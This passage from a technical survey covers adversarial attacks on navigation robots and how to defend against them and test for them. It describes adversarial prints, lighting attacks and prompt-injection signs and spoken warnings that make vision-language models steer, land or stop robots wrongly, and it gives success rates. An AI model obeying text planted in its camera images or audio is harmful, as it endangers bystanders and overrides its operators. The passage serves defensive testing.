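Suppose the carrier's camera covers 90° and produces images 640 pixels wide. Seen straight on, a print 30 cm wide spans 96 pixels at a distance of 1 m but only 16 at 6 m, so most of its detail is lost. From 60° to the side, it looks half as wide. If the carrier is turning at 45° a second and each exposure lasts 20 ms, the image smears by about 5 pixels.

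To make a print that survives these changes, the attacker optimises it over many views at once, maximising the average error

(1/N) Σ L(vᵢ, P)

where L is the network's error, P is the print and v₁ to v_N are N views of the scene from different places. Details that work from only one spot contribute little to the average, so the optimisation favours those that work from most of them.

Chen, Tu and colleagues measured the difference in simulation (*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, 2024). Their robot searched homes for objects using a network that outlines each object it recognises, and the attackers had full access to that network.

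| Print on a television | Views in which the network missed the television |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Random colours | 30% |
| Optimised for one view | 74% |
| Optimised for 20 views | 89% |
| Same, with its transparency optimised too | 98% |

Chen and colleagues describe a test on 100 new views, but their percentages are consistent with a total of 121 views, so the score may include the 20 views they optimised for.

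The robot still found the television in 60% of runs, down from 100%, despite missing it in 98% of views. Across six kinds of object, the average success rate fell from 94.85% to 72.46%. The success rate for the bed did not fall, but the robot took a less direct route to it. The closed loop helps because the robot gets a new view at every step and may need only one good one. If each view had an independent 1.65% chance of revealing the television, the robot would have a 56% chance of seeing it at least once in 50 views.

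The comparison is rough for two reasons. The software that rendered the driving tests cannot show transparency, so the print looked different there. Chen and colleagues also report 100 runs, but 100 runs cannot produce a success rate like 93.75%. That rate fits 15 successes in 16, so the results for single objects probably come from few runs. The team did not print a patch or test one on a real robot.

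### Objects that stop or redirect a robot

Other attacks try to control where the robot goes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (*Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, 2024) changed the surface colours of simulated furniture so that a robot following written directions would stop beside it or go to a place the attacker had chosen. The robot ran HAMT, a model that moves between fixed points in scanned homes and receives a panorama at each one. Yang and colleagues again had full access to the model. They tested the attack with directions that had not been used to train the model or the attack. In these tests, they moved the robot along its correct route as far as the changed object, so the results apply only to robots that get that far.

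| Outcome | Short directions: normal, then changed object | Long directions: normal, then changed object |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the object (stopping attack) | 1%, then 76% | 14%, then 25% |
| Ends at the attacker's destination (redirecting attack) | 4%, then 22% | 6%, then 20% |
| Ends at the right destination (redirecting attack) | 82%, then 54% | 59%, then 26% |

Leading the robot off course was easier than leading it to a chosen place. The attack meant to make the robot stop worked much less well when the directions were long, probably because a model trained on long routes has learned not to stop early.

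In a smaller comparison, optimising the furniture for three successive viewpoints instead of one again strengthened the attack, raising arrivals at the attacker's destination from 4% to 19%. The robot also followed the attacker's path more closely when the object appeared larger along the route. Every object in the study filled at least 40% of one view, which is easy for a sofa but possible for a sheet of paper on a wall only from very close up.

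Both of these attacks require access to the robot's own network, but an attacker may succeed with a related one. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a patch designed on one vision-language-action model for robot arms cut the success rate of another from 98% to 6%. The average across four more-specialised versions fell from 97% to 44%. When the researchers designed the patch on a model trained with real-world recordings, success rates stayed higher, at 40% and 62%. They call this setting physical, but these scores also appear to come from a simulated benchmark. All the attacked models are derived from the model used to design the patch, and a robot arm at a table sees a printed patch from fewer distances than a moving robot does. Still, a developer who builds on a public model cannot rely on keeping the finished version secret to prevent such attacks.

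Changes in appearance can mislead a robot that uses a camera to recognise things or choose movements. They don't mislead a robot that uses only lidar, because lidar measures distance rather than colour. Many robots have both sensors, so the tester has to find out which one the policy relies on. The first NAVER policy, for example, ignored its colour camera, so a printed image would hardly have affected it.

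### AdvNav and attacks without the model's internals

*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) attacks navigation models without looking inside them. Its program lays a faint, smooth pattern, similar to haze, over every image from a simulated robot's camera. It repeats the same trip with changes to the pattern and keeps those that take the robot further from its goal. If a change doesn't alter the robot's route, the program keeps it only if it makes the model less sure of the right move. The model's confidence was the more useful signal in a smaller test, where the attack succeeded in 31% of cases using only the route, 46% using only confidence and 48% using both.

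The table gives the share of runs that succeeded undisturbed but failed under attack. MapGPT is a navigation system that uses a general image-and-language model to choose where to go next. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested it with two such models.

| Disturbance, each tuned by repeated trials | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
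| Black patch over part of the image | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Random noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

The black patch was the most harmful of the three simpler disturbances for HAMT and the least harmful for MapGPT. A tester who tried only one of the three disturbances could easily rank the systems in the wrong order.

The MapGPT figures probably overstate the attack's effect. The program could make up to 200 attempts on each route, and a general language model may answer differently each time. Depending on the row, the percentages for GPT-4V fit 63 to 76 undisturbed successes in 165 runs, which suggests that outcomes varied between runs even without an attack. A robot that fails a route 10% of the time without an attack has an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts. To separate the attack's effect from chance, the tester would have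 to give the undisturbed robot the same number of attempts. HAMT always takes the move it scores highest, so its 49.70% is less likely to be inflated by chance.

Li, Jiang and colleagues compare their pattern to fog or dust on the lens, but they added it with software and designed a new pattern for each route. The attacker also needs to know the probability that the model assigns to each possible move, which no visitor can see. The most exposed robots are those that send camera images over a network where someone could alter the images. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a defence but did not test it.

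### Switched lighting

Anyone near a light switch can change the brightness of a room. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, November 2025) tested how lighting changes affect robot navigation in simulated homes. The two policies tested were SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest routes, and FLaRe, which is SPOC after further reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a change of lighting made the robot fail to find an object that it had found under normal light.

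| Lighting | SPOC | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|
| One random, steady brightness | 23% | 12% |
| Steady brightness found by a search | 60% | 47% |
| Same, plus one switch on or off | 63% | 48% |
| Same, plus many switches at random moments | 86% | 48% |
| Same, plus many switches at chosen moments | 96% | 53% |

In the last row, the program worked out at every step what the robot would do next with the light on and with it off, then chose the setting that turned the robot further from its goal. A person in the room cannot do that, but they can flick the switch repeatedly, as in the row above. This was nearly as harmful to SPOC but added almost no harm for FLaRe.

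The search for a harmful brightness also made several attempts at each run and counted the run as a failure if any attempt failed. If a random brightness makes SPOC fail 23% of the time, four independent attempts would produce at least one failure in 65% of cases, slightly more than the search achieved. SPOC's results also seem to vary even when the lighting doesn't change, since the percentages under normal light correspond to between 99 and 106 successes in 200 runs, depending on the comparison. The search may therefore have found few brightness levels that are especially harmful. Repeated attempts and ordinary variation are less able to explain the effect of frequent switching, at least for SPOC.

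Poor light did little harm to the camera-only policy in *ROBUSTNAV*, but that robot only had to reach given coordinates. SPOC and FLaRe had to recognise an object, which may need a clearer image.

Lighting matters even without an adversary, because many offices have motion-activated lamps. A tester can easily check the carrier's response by driving the same route with the lights on, off and switching every few seconds. Robots that steer by colour images are vulnerable to these changes. Lidar works in a dark room because it supplies its own light, but a robot that also needs a camera to recognise the person it is tracking may still lose them. Li and colleagues leave defences, including training with varied lighting, to future work.

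### Signs that a robot reads as instructions

Some robots use a large image-and-language model to decide what to do based on their camera images. If an image contains writing, the model may treat the words as instructions, even though a stranger wrote them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The robot may interpret the message correctly and still be wrong to obey it, as with a stranger's beckoning gesture.

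Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues designed signs to exploit this in *CHAI* (2025, revised 2026). Their attacker can query the same model in advance and knows the prompts the robot sends it, but has no access to its internals. A program proposes short texts, keeps those that work, and then adjusts the sign's appearance. In the summary of their results, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts to mislead a drone that tracks a car, 81.8% for a self-driving car and 72.8% for a drone making an emergency landing. The detailed results for car tracking are slightly lower, at 92.0% and 92.5%. They describe all three tests as simulations, although the driving images were real street photographs.

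| Task | What counted as success for the attacker | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone looks for a police car | The model identifies a civilian car with a sign on it as the police car | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Car drives in a street | The model chooses the manoeuvre the attacker wants | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| Drone has to land | The model chooses a crowded roof over an empty one | 72.8% | 66.4% |
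| Small real vehicle faces an obstacle | The model answers that the vehicle should proceed | 87.8–92.5% | 42.1–54.3% |

Success in every row means a wrong answer about still images. In the last row, the images were photographs of scenes containing printed signs, taken with the vehicle's own camera under different lighting and from different positions. This is good evidence that a printed sign can cause wrong answers through a real camera, but it doesn't measure how often the vehicle would collide with something.

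Some of the InternVL2.5 answers that appear to follow the sign are ordinary errors, because the model also gave the attacker's answer when there was no sign. It did so in 17% of the photographs from the real vehicle and in 33% of a second set of street photographs, where adding a sign raised the figure only to 51%. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in at most about 6% of cases.

Burbano and colleagues also used the model's answers to steer a simulated drone through complete landings. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs, even though its height, its viewing angle and the light kept changing. A sign may become easier to read as the robot approaches, whereas a single good view can reveal a hidden television.

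Optimising over many images helped the signs, as it had helped the prints. A landing sign tuned separately for each image succeeded on 84% of those images but only 48% of new ones. A sign tuned for the whole set succeeded on 73% of the images in that set and 71% of new ones. A landing sign with well-chosen words but a plain appearance worked on GPT-4o only 26% of the time, so a sign handwritten by a prankster would probably work less often than the headline figures.

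In one case, GPT-4o generated a warning that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but still recommended moving forward because of the sign. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be less susceptible to such signs, so the tester should use the exact model the robot runs.

Text does not mislead a policy that cannot read. Such policies include those that steer by distance readings and most small camera networks trained only to drive or to recognise a fixed list of objects. A network that recognises stop signs could react to a fake one, but not to a sentence. The risk is greatest when a model that can read also chooses the destination or the next movement. If the model only describes the scene and other software decides what to do, a sign can still mislead the robot by causing a false description, as with the police car.

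### Keeping orders outside the model

Burbano and colleagues propose, but did not test, filters that detect writing in the image or injected commands in the model's answer, further training of the model, and methods that can prove the model resists a patch of limited size. A filter for English words would not be enough, because the model also obeyed signs in Chinese and Spanish. Blocking all writing would stop the robot from reading genuine signs, such as those road workers hold up. Accepting instructions only from known people works in a home but not on a public street.

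In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested a defence in which a separate program with fixed rules checks each of the robot's actions against a mission that the operator has digitally signed. The mission states the robot, the object, the permitted rooms and the time limit. The language model can propose any plan, and the defence does not depend on it recognising a trick. The program also tracks where each piece of information came from, so a destination that the robot read on a wall cannot replace the one the operator signed.

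In 240 trials, two language models followed a false instruction 109 times, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. It also blocked a separate set of 11 attacks written by hand. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary and have not yet tested the defence on a robot or in a simulator.

The approach suits the carrier, whose deliveries have a known destination. Even if a notice about a closed room is correct, the carrier would have to ask its operator before going elsewhere. But the mission check cannot detect that the carrier has mistaken one package for another, and the permitted route may well lead into an obstacle. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore pair it with a separate safety check. The mission check also has to let the robot stop, so it offers little protection against someone who only wants to keep the robot from moving.

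### False spoken warnings

A robot with a microphone can turn speech into text and pass it to the language model that chooses its actions. If a loudspeaker plays a false warning, the model may stop the robot just as it would for a real one. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (April 2026), Steinberg and Gal tested how often this happens and whether better instructions to the model prevent it.

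The study showed four models computer-generated pictures of a home, gave them a household task and added a short warning, written as if a speech recogniser had transcribed it. Each model then picked an action from a list of 25. No sound was played and no robot moved, so the study measures only decisions. It leaves out echoes, background noise and speech recognition errors, any of which could make a real warning, true or false, less effective.

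The researchers compared seven versions of the prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, including one with no defence. The table averages the four models' results for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" includes needless calls for human help and pauses to acknowledge the warning.

| Defence in the prompt | Robot stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 72.1% |
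| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Become cautious instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through a series of checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Act only on several warnings close together | 9.1% | 40.9% |

Instructing the model to obey only registered voices did little, because it receives a transcript that doesn't identify the speaker. Other defences replaced many of the stops with delays. When the prompt described all audio as unreliable, Qwen3-VL stopped in 10% of trials but paused to acknowledge the warning in another 88%. Some of these pauses were unrelated to the attack, since Qwen3-VL also paused in trials without a false warning. Steinberg and Gal give inconsistent rates for pauses in those trials, 5–25% in one place and up to 59.8% in another.

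The more serious side effect is that every defence that reduced false stops also weakened the response to genuine hazards, as Steinberg and Gal report. When told to distrust all audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. A false warning can use exactly the same words as a true one, so the model needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as who spoke or what the sensors detect. False warnings about hazards that should have been visible in the image rarely caused a stop, which suggests that the models checked the warnings against the image.

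Repeating a warning did not reliably make it more effective, but for every model, two different warnings were more effective than the same one given twice. The models seem to treat different warnings as independent reports of the same emergency. A tester who only repeats a single recording may therefore underestimate how much warnings can affect a model.

Removing safety training does not solve the problem either. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen3-VL from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. With all warnings and prompts pooled, this version stopped for 14.5% of false warnings, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. It also disrupted its own task far more often without an attack.

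How the robot receives its orders made a clearer difference. When the operator's instructions and the surrounding speech both arrived as audio, false warnings stopped the models in 5–14% of trials, again pooled over all warnings and prompts. When the operator typed instructions through a separate channel, false warnings stopped them in 2–4%. Steinberg and Gal also recommend verifying the speaker before any text reaches the model and leaving emergency stops to a separate system, but they did not test these measures. Speaker verification alone would also make the robot ignore a stranger who shouts because it is about to hit them.

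Spoken warnings do not affect robots that have no microphone or never pass speech to the part that chooses actions. A robot that recognises only a fixed spoken "stop" can still halt for a recording of that word, but a false story about a hazard will not affect it. A needless stop is often less harmful than failing to stop when necessary, though not if the robot blocks an exit.

### Running these tests in a corridor

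Each planted item needs a harmless counterpart. A print with random colours shows whether any bright rectangle on the cupboard would have had the same effect, as was partly the case with the television. A sign needs a board of the same size with unrelated text, and a spoken warning an unrelated sentence in the same voice at the same volume. The tester should start the carrier from several distances and angles, and count completed runs rather than single images. Obstacles should be foam blocks, with nobody in the carrier's path, since a sign that works may make it drive forward.

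For spoken warnings, the tester should play recordings through a loudspeaker in the corridor, so that the trial includes the microphone and the speech recogniser. Half the runs should contain a real hazard. For example, a foam dummy could roll out of a doorway, with a colleague shouting as it starts to move and before the camera can see it. If a new prompt cuts false stops from 14 in 20 runs to 2 in 20, but also cuts stops for the hidden dummy from 19 in 20 to 3 in 20, the carrier has merely stopped responding to speech.

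## Making the robot withstand the tests

If a robot fails a test, its developer can retrain the policy or add a safety layer that overrides it. Either change can make the robot worse at something it used to do well, so the tester has to repeat the tests the robot had already passed, including the runs in which nobody disturbs it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network to make its average error on a set of examples as small as possible. Adversarial training adjusts it to minimise

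(1/n) Σ max L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + μ)), with the maximum taken over every change μ no larger than ε

where xᵢ is one of n readings, yᵢ is the right answer for it, f is the network and L is the error. The maximum represents an opponent who may alter each reading by up to ε and picks the alteration that causes the largest error. The network has to learn the right answer even for that altered reading. Finding the worst alteration exactly takes too long, so developers usually approximate it. They calculate in which direction each pixel would have to change to raise the error, then change every pixel that way.

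Lechner and colleagues, whose carrier made more unwanted mode changes after strong adversarial training of its gesture network, extended the method to the network that steered the robot. This network takes 541 distances from a laser scanner and chooses one of seven movements: stay, or drive forward or backward, either straight or to one side. They wanted to guarantee that it would never drive forward at a close obstacle. In place of small changes to single readings, they defined large sets of scans, called safety domains, in which every forward movement counts as an error. Training then minimised

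average error on the examples + λ × average of the largest error in each domain

where λ sets how much the rule matters. To cover every scan in a domain, they fed the network a range for each reading and calculated, layer by layer, the range of possible outputs. This gives an upper limit on the error, so a network that stays within the limit provably obeys the rule. The limit can be too pessimistic, though, and may force the network to be more cautious than the rule requires.

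| The robot must not drive forward if | Correct on held-out scans | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| (no rule) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring front readings are under 20 cm and the rest are under 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One front reading is under 20 cm and the rest are under 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One front reading is under 20 cm and the rest are under 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The unprotected network passed all seven scenarios, but the researchers could construct a scan with a large object 10 cm ahead for which its output was to drive forward. The protected networks could not be fooled this way, but they navigated worse. The first failed two scenarios, driving around boxes and driving along a narrow hallway, and the second also failed to get through a gate. The drop from seven passes to five and then four is unlikely to be chance, even with so few scenarios, because accuracy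 on 570 held-out scans also fell and each stricter network failed every scenario that the looser one had failed.

### What the theorem proves

Lechner and colleagues also prove that the average error of such networks is no larger inside the safety domains than outside them. Training continues until the largest error in any domain is at most a threshold δ, so the average inside cannot exceed δ. They assume that the training error stays at or above δ and that the error on new data is at least as large as the training error, so the average outside is at least δ. They also assume that the domains are bounded and that the rule never contradicts an example.

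This result is weaker than the paper's title, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, suggests. The theorem compares two regions of one network rather than two ways of training, so it does not prove that the rule adds any errors. It also depends heavily on the assumption about δ, and does not apply to a network that fits its examples more closely than δ. To argue that the added errors gather near the edge of the rule, the researchers must also assume that the error on one scan does not depend on very different scans, and that retraining alone does not change the errors. The experiments are consistent with errors gathering near the edge, since the first two protected networks failed only while driving forward, where the rule is close to taking effect.

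### Whether larger networks remove the cost

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 networks to find out whether newer techniques had solved the problem. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate), smoother internal functions, better training settings, and a method that disturbs both the network's inputs and its parameters during training.

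The first task was driving in simulation. In summer and winter conditions, which the training had covered, most of the normally trained networks completed all 200 runs without leaving the road. When adversarial training used a large ε, no network drove safely. Adversarial training also made every type of network worse in autumn and at night, which the training had not covered, so resistance to tiny pixel changes did not carry over to these new conditions.

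The second task was gesture recognition, and here size helped.

| Network and training | Correct on new images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, normal training | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Largest transformer, normal training | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Largest transformer, adversarial training with disturbed parameters | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The attacks used images from the same source as the training images. These are easier than the new images, which is probably why the last network scored higher under attack. The defence did not measurably reduce the largest network's accuracy. That network was still about five points less accurate than the small, unprotected one, and just short of the 90% that the researchers considered necessary on the robot.

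The third task was the laser-scanner rule. Making the steering network 16 times as large brought little improvement, and no network trained with a rule reached the 80% accuracy considered necessary for this task. The 2022 paper also explains that the training scans were spread evenly over the seven movements. Three of these go forward, so a network that never drove forward and got everything else right would score four sevenths, or 57.1%. In the 2021 study, the network with the strictest rule scored 57.3% on its training scans. It had probably learned never to drive forward, which satisfies the rule but makes the robot useless.

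Recent work applies similar defences to vision-language-action models, which are far larger. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrain only the part that processes images. They teach it to produce similar internal values for a clean image and for the same image with an adversarial patch. This training may also make the network ignore differences that matter.

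Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found this with a robot arm. They searched for settings of a fixed spotlight that would make the arm fail. In simulation, the worst settings reduced its success rate to zero on all three sets of tasks, from 58–89% without the spotlight. The standard remedy is to train on images with randomly altered colours, brightness and sharpness. After this training, the simulated arm succeeded in 47–93% of tasks under the spotlight, and its success rate without the spotlight dropped noticeably in only one set, from 58% to 50%.

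On the real arm, Watanabe and colleagues asked for either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The undefended model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials. The defended one succeeded in at most 48.8%, about the same as picking at random, because it had learned to ignore colour. When they altered everything except the hue, the model succeeded in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. A well-chosen defence can therefore improve clean performance too, but the developer has to know which features the task depends on. If the carrier recognises its person by a red jacket, training on random hues could make it follow someone in a blue one.

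Neither study used a mobile robot, so they do not overturn the earlier results on steering. They do show that the performance lost to robustness training depends heavily on which changes the training includes. In the successful version, the researchers drew changes to each image at random from a range broad enough to include very bad lighting, rather than searching for the worst change.

### Training on faults that really happen

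*NavRL++* applies the same idea to navigation. Xu and colleagues first trained a policy in a clean simulation, then continued training with the faults they had met on real robots and had tested one at a time. For example, they hid 30% of the moving obstacles at random and made the simulated robot respond up to 40% more strongly or weakly to commands. They trained two kinds of network this way, one that receives only current information and one that also receives the positions of obstacles over the past two seconds. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across three levels of crowding, with all the faults present.

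| Network | Trained with faults? | Fixed obstacles only | Moving obstacles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current moment | No | 98.8–99.6% | 82.8–90.3% |
| Current moment | Yes | 66.4–71.0% | 82.8–89.0% |
| With memory | No | 99.6–99.8% | 76.5–86.5% |
| With memory | Yes | 99.8–99.9% | 84.0–92.5% |

Training with faults raised the success rate of the network with memory by 6–7 percentage points among moving obstacles. The network without memory did not improve there and became much worse among fixed obstacles. Memory probably matters because a policy that receives only the current observation cannot distinguish a hidden obstacle from empty space. But this does not explain why the retrained network without memory did better when moving obstacles were added, and Xu and colleagues offer no explanation.

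The complete method beats the simplest network by only one or two points among moving obstacles. Its main advantage is smoothness, since it changes speed about half as much. Training with few obstacles first and then adding more raised the success rate after the second stage by about 10 points.

All these figures come from simulation. Xu and colleagues also report that the policy can hesitate or move back and forth when it has less than 10–20 cm of clearance on each side. The carrier would have 7.5 cm on each side when passing a person standing in the middle of the two-metre corridor, so this policy might well get stuck there.

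### Training against an opponent

Random faults rarely strike at the worst moment. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a second network to choose when to disturb a walking humanoid. The attacker can alter the robot's readings, its commands and the strength of its motors. It earns a reward when the robot tilts, wobbles or falls, and pays a price λ for every step on which it interferes:

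total reward − λ × number of steps attacked

Because of this penalty, the attacker saves its interference for moments when the robot is vulnerable, such as the step from flat ground onto a staircase. Training alternates between improving the attacker and improving the robot.

In simulation, a policy trained on random disturbances withstood 94.4% of random disturbances but none of those chosen by an attacker. The policy trained against an attacker withstood 97.4% of the random disturbances and 95.7% of the chosen ones. If training and testing used the same attacker, a new one might still defeat this policy, as happened to the retrained runner in the humanoid games of Gleave and colleagues.

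An attacker that interfered at every step made the robot too cautious. When the attacker's disturbances were strong, the policy trained against it did worse on clean runs than one trained on random disturbances. Selective attacks reduced clean performance more slowly.

The real humanoid then crossed five kinds of ground, 20 times each with both policies.

| Ground | Trained on random disturbances | Trained against the selective attacker |
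|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The differences on slopes and stairs are unlikely to be chance (p about 0.03 and 0.02). Each of the other three could be, though they are all in the same direction. This is good evidence that selective adversarial training can work outside simulation, but it concerns balance, not navigation. A navigation version would need an attacker that controls a simulated person and is penalized for each second that person spends in the robot's way.

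People can also play the opponent. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, asked 25 participants to make a simulated robot arm drop things. Each participant spent about ten minutes using keyboard commands to pull one object from the robot's grip, while the robot learned which grips held. Afterwards, the robot tried 50 grasps with random pulls. Averaged over the five objects, it kept hold in 47% of tests after training with people, 47% after training with a computer adversary and 26% after training alone. The benefit came mostly from a bottle and a stick, which the robot could easily pick up with a poor grip, and there was no benefit for a half-nut.

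The participants should have had an advantage over the computer opponent because they could tell which way a grip was weak. Some exploited this, but not everyone kept trying to win. One participant stopped using the pulls that were difficult for the robot, apparently to help it. The same is likely to happen when a carrier is trained on recordings of volunteers getting in its way, so whoever trains it should check whether the volunteers were still trying at the end of the session. Volunteers also cannot supply as much practice as a computer opponent.

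### Safety layers

A safety layer can work with any policy without retraining it, but its own sensors and its assumptions about people limit how reliable it is.

| Layer | What it has to detect | What it assumes about people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based stop | Anything near the robot | They approach no faster than a set speed | Frequent stops |
| Filter that corrects commands | Positions and speeds of the robot and of people | Their movement stays close to a prediction | Detours, and sometimes no permitted command |
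| Separate channel for orders | Who sent an order | Only authorised people can use the channel | Useful information from strangers has to wait |

The distance-based stop is the simplest option. To allow for someone walking towards it, the carrier would have to brake for anything within its stopping gap of 2.1 m. In a corridor two metres wide, it would then stop for almost everyone coming the other way. The rule also fails if the sensor misses the obstacle, as when the map-and-plan robot's laser missed the upper part of a high chair.

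A filter tries to keep the robot moving. It usually relies on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In *CBF-RL* (2025), h is the distance to the centre of the nearest obstacle minus the radii of the obstacle and the robot. As Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, set it out, a command u is permitted if

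L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes in situation x. Its first term is the change that happens whatever the robot does, and its second is the change that the command causes. In the simplest case, the right side is −α times h, so the safety gap can shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly as it closes. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖². If the policy's command is already permitted, the filter leaves it unchanged.

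Suppose h is the carrier's distance from a person minus a margin of 10 cm, and α is 1 per second. If the person stands still 60 cm ahead, h is 0.5 m and the carrier may drive at up to 0.5 m/s. If the person is 1.1 m away and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, h is 1.0 m. The gap may then shrink at no more than 1.0 m/s, so the carrier has to reverse at 0.5 m/s or faster. If a wall behind the carrier stops it from reversing, no command meets the condition.

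The carrier's brakes limit how large α can be. A carrier that slows down along the limit in front of a stationary person decelerates at α times its speed. At 1.0 m/s, the carrier can manage the 1.0 m/s² that an α of 1 requires, but not the 2.0 m/s² that an α of 2 requires, so with an α of 2 the filter would permit speeds from which the carrier cannot stop in time. Latency makes this worse, because the gap has already shrunk by the time the robot responds.

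### Filters on real robots

Most filters need to know where people are and how fast they are moving. This is easy in a simulator, but *CBF-RL* reports that errors in a real robot's estimate of its situation hinder filters that run during operation. It instead uses the filter during training, where the filter corrects the simulated robot's commands and the reward encourages safe ones, so the policy learns to need fewer corrections. If the robot then runs without the filter, it no longer has an independent check on the policy.

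Yoo and colleagues built a filter that corrects a robot's commands using only a camera and the robot's speed. They first made a photorealistic copy of the building, where a conventional filter with exact positions corrected the commands of several navigation policies. A small network then learned to produce the same corrections from three recent camera images. The conventional filter could use a person's position only if the person appeared in at least one of those images, because otherwise the network would have had to copy corrections based on information it lacked.

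In real trials with moving people, this filter reduced collisions and helped learned camera policies complete their tasks, but it has four weaknesses. It allows more for people changing speed than for people changing direction, so a walker who suddenly turns back is a good test of it. It needs a simulated copy of each new building. It is a network that imitates the conventional filter, so it lacks that filter's mathematical guarantee. It also depends on the same kind of images as the policy it corrects, so low sun or a misleading print could affect both at once.

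*NavRL++* has a similar problem. Its optional filter rules out velocities that would lead to a collision if every obstacle kept its current velocity. But the filter and the policy get their obstacle data from the same software, so if that software misses a pedestrian, the filter will not correct the policy's mistake. In dense crowds, the filter may find no safe velocity, in which case it stops the robot. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports trials of another filter on a physical robot among tracked pedestrians. That filter corrected a conventional planner with no safety rules of its own, so the trials provide little evidence of how the filter would handle the odd commands a learned policy can produce.

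A filter can also hide a bad policy from the tester, so the log should record both the policy's command and the one the motors received. If the carrier touched nobody but the filter had to intervene in 15 of 20 runs, the safe result is due to the filter and will not hold in places where the filter's sensor works poorly. Runs with a foam dummy and the filter switched off show what the policy would do alone.

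A filter of this kind can't stop a robot from obeying the wrong person, because following a stranger at a safe distance satisfies every condition on h. The separate channel for orders, such as the signed missions of *AuthGuard-R*, is meant to prevent this. The channel doesn't need sensors to judge the scene or predictions of how people will move, but it does need a secure way to identify the sender. Anyone nearby must still be able to stop the robot without using the channel.

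### When stopping is the fallback

Every layer described so far falls back on a stop when it finds nothing better. For automated vehicles, the standard SAE J3016 calls the result a minimal risk condition, the state, usually a stop, that a vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. *When Stopping Fails* argues that this treats the surroundings as if they could always adapt to a stationary vehicle. It collects cases in which they could not:

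- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked them.
- In 2025, a delivery robot held up a fire engine in Hollywood.
- During a storm in Austin, several automated cars pulled over as designed, but in places where they partly blocked traffic.
- In 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

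These cases show that a stop can cause harm, but not how often it does. The paper does not count the stops that prevented a collision, and it acknowledges that companies and cities report incidents inconsistently. One of its examples is also unclear. It says a sudden stop worsened the injuries of a pedestrian trapped under a car, but elsewhere it describes the same kind of accident as a dragging, which would mean the car was moving.

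The paper accepts that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash, but objects to vehicles that stop in a bad place and then cannot be moved. In several of the cases, police officers or firefighters had to contact the company's remote staff or take manual control of the vehicle. Remote staff usually advise the vehicle rather than drive it, and remote driving depends on a fast, reliable connection. The paper recommends that vehicles choose better places to stop and learn to recognise people with the authority to direct them.

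The first part is easier for the carrier than for a car. If it stops in the middle of the two-metre corridor, it leaves 70 cm on either side. If it stops against the wall, it leaves 1.4 m on one side, enough for most people to get past. When contact is imminent, it should brake on the spot. When it has only lost track of its person, it can drive slowly to the wall first, provided its distance sensor still works. If the sensor has failed, it has to stay where it is, and someone must be able to push it aside. The developer therefore has to choose between making the carrier easy to move and making it hard to steal, because a bored visitor can unlock any wheels that a passer-by can.

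A tester can measure the result by triggering the fallback at 20 random points along the route. At each point, the tester records how much of the corridor remains free and how long someone who has never handled the carrier takes to move it out of the way.

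## Deciding whether the robot may work among the public

Volunteers in a trial stop interfering with the robot when the run ends, but in public the same person may get in its way every week, and nobody has agreed to take part. Before releasing a robot, the person responsible should compare its test results with what people do to robots already working in public.

### What deployed robots meet

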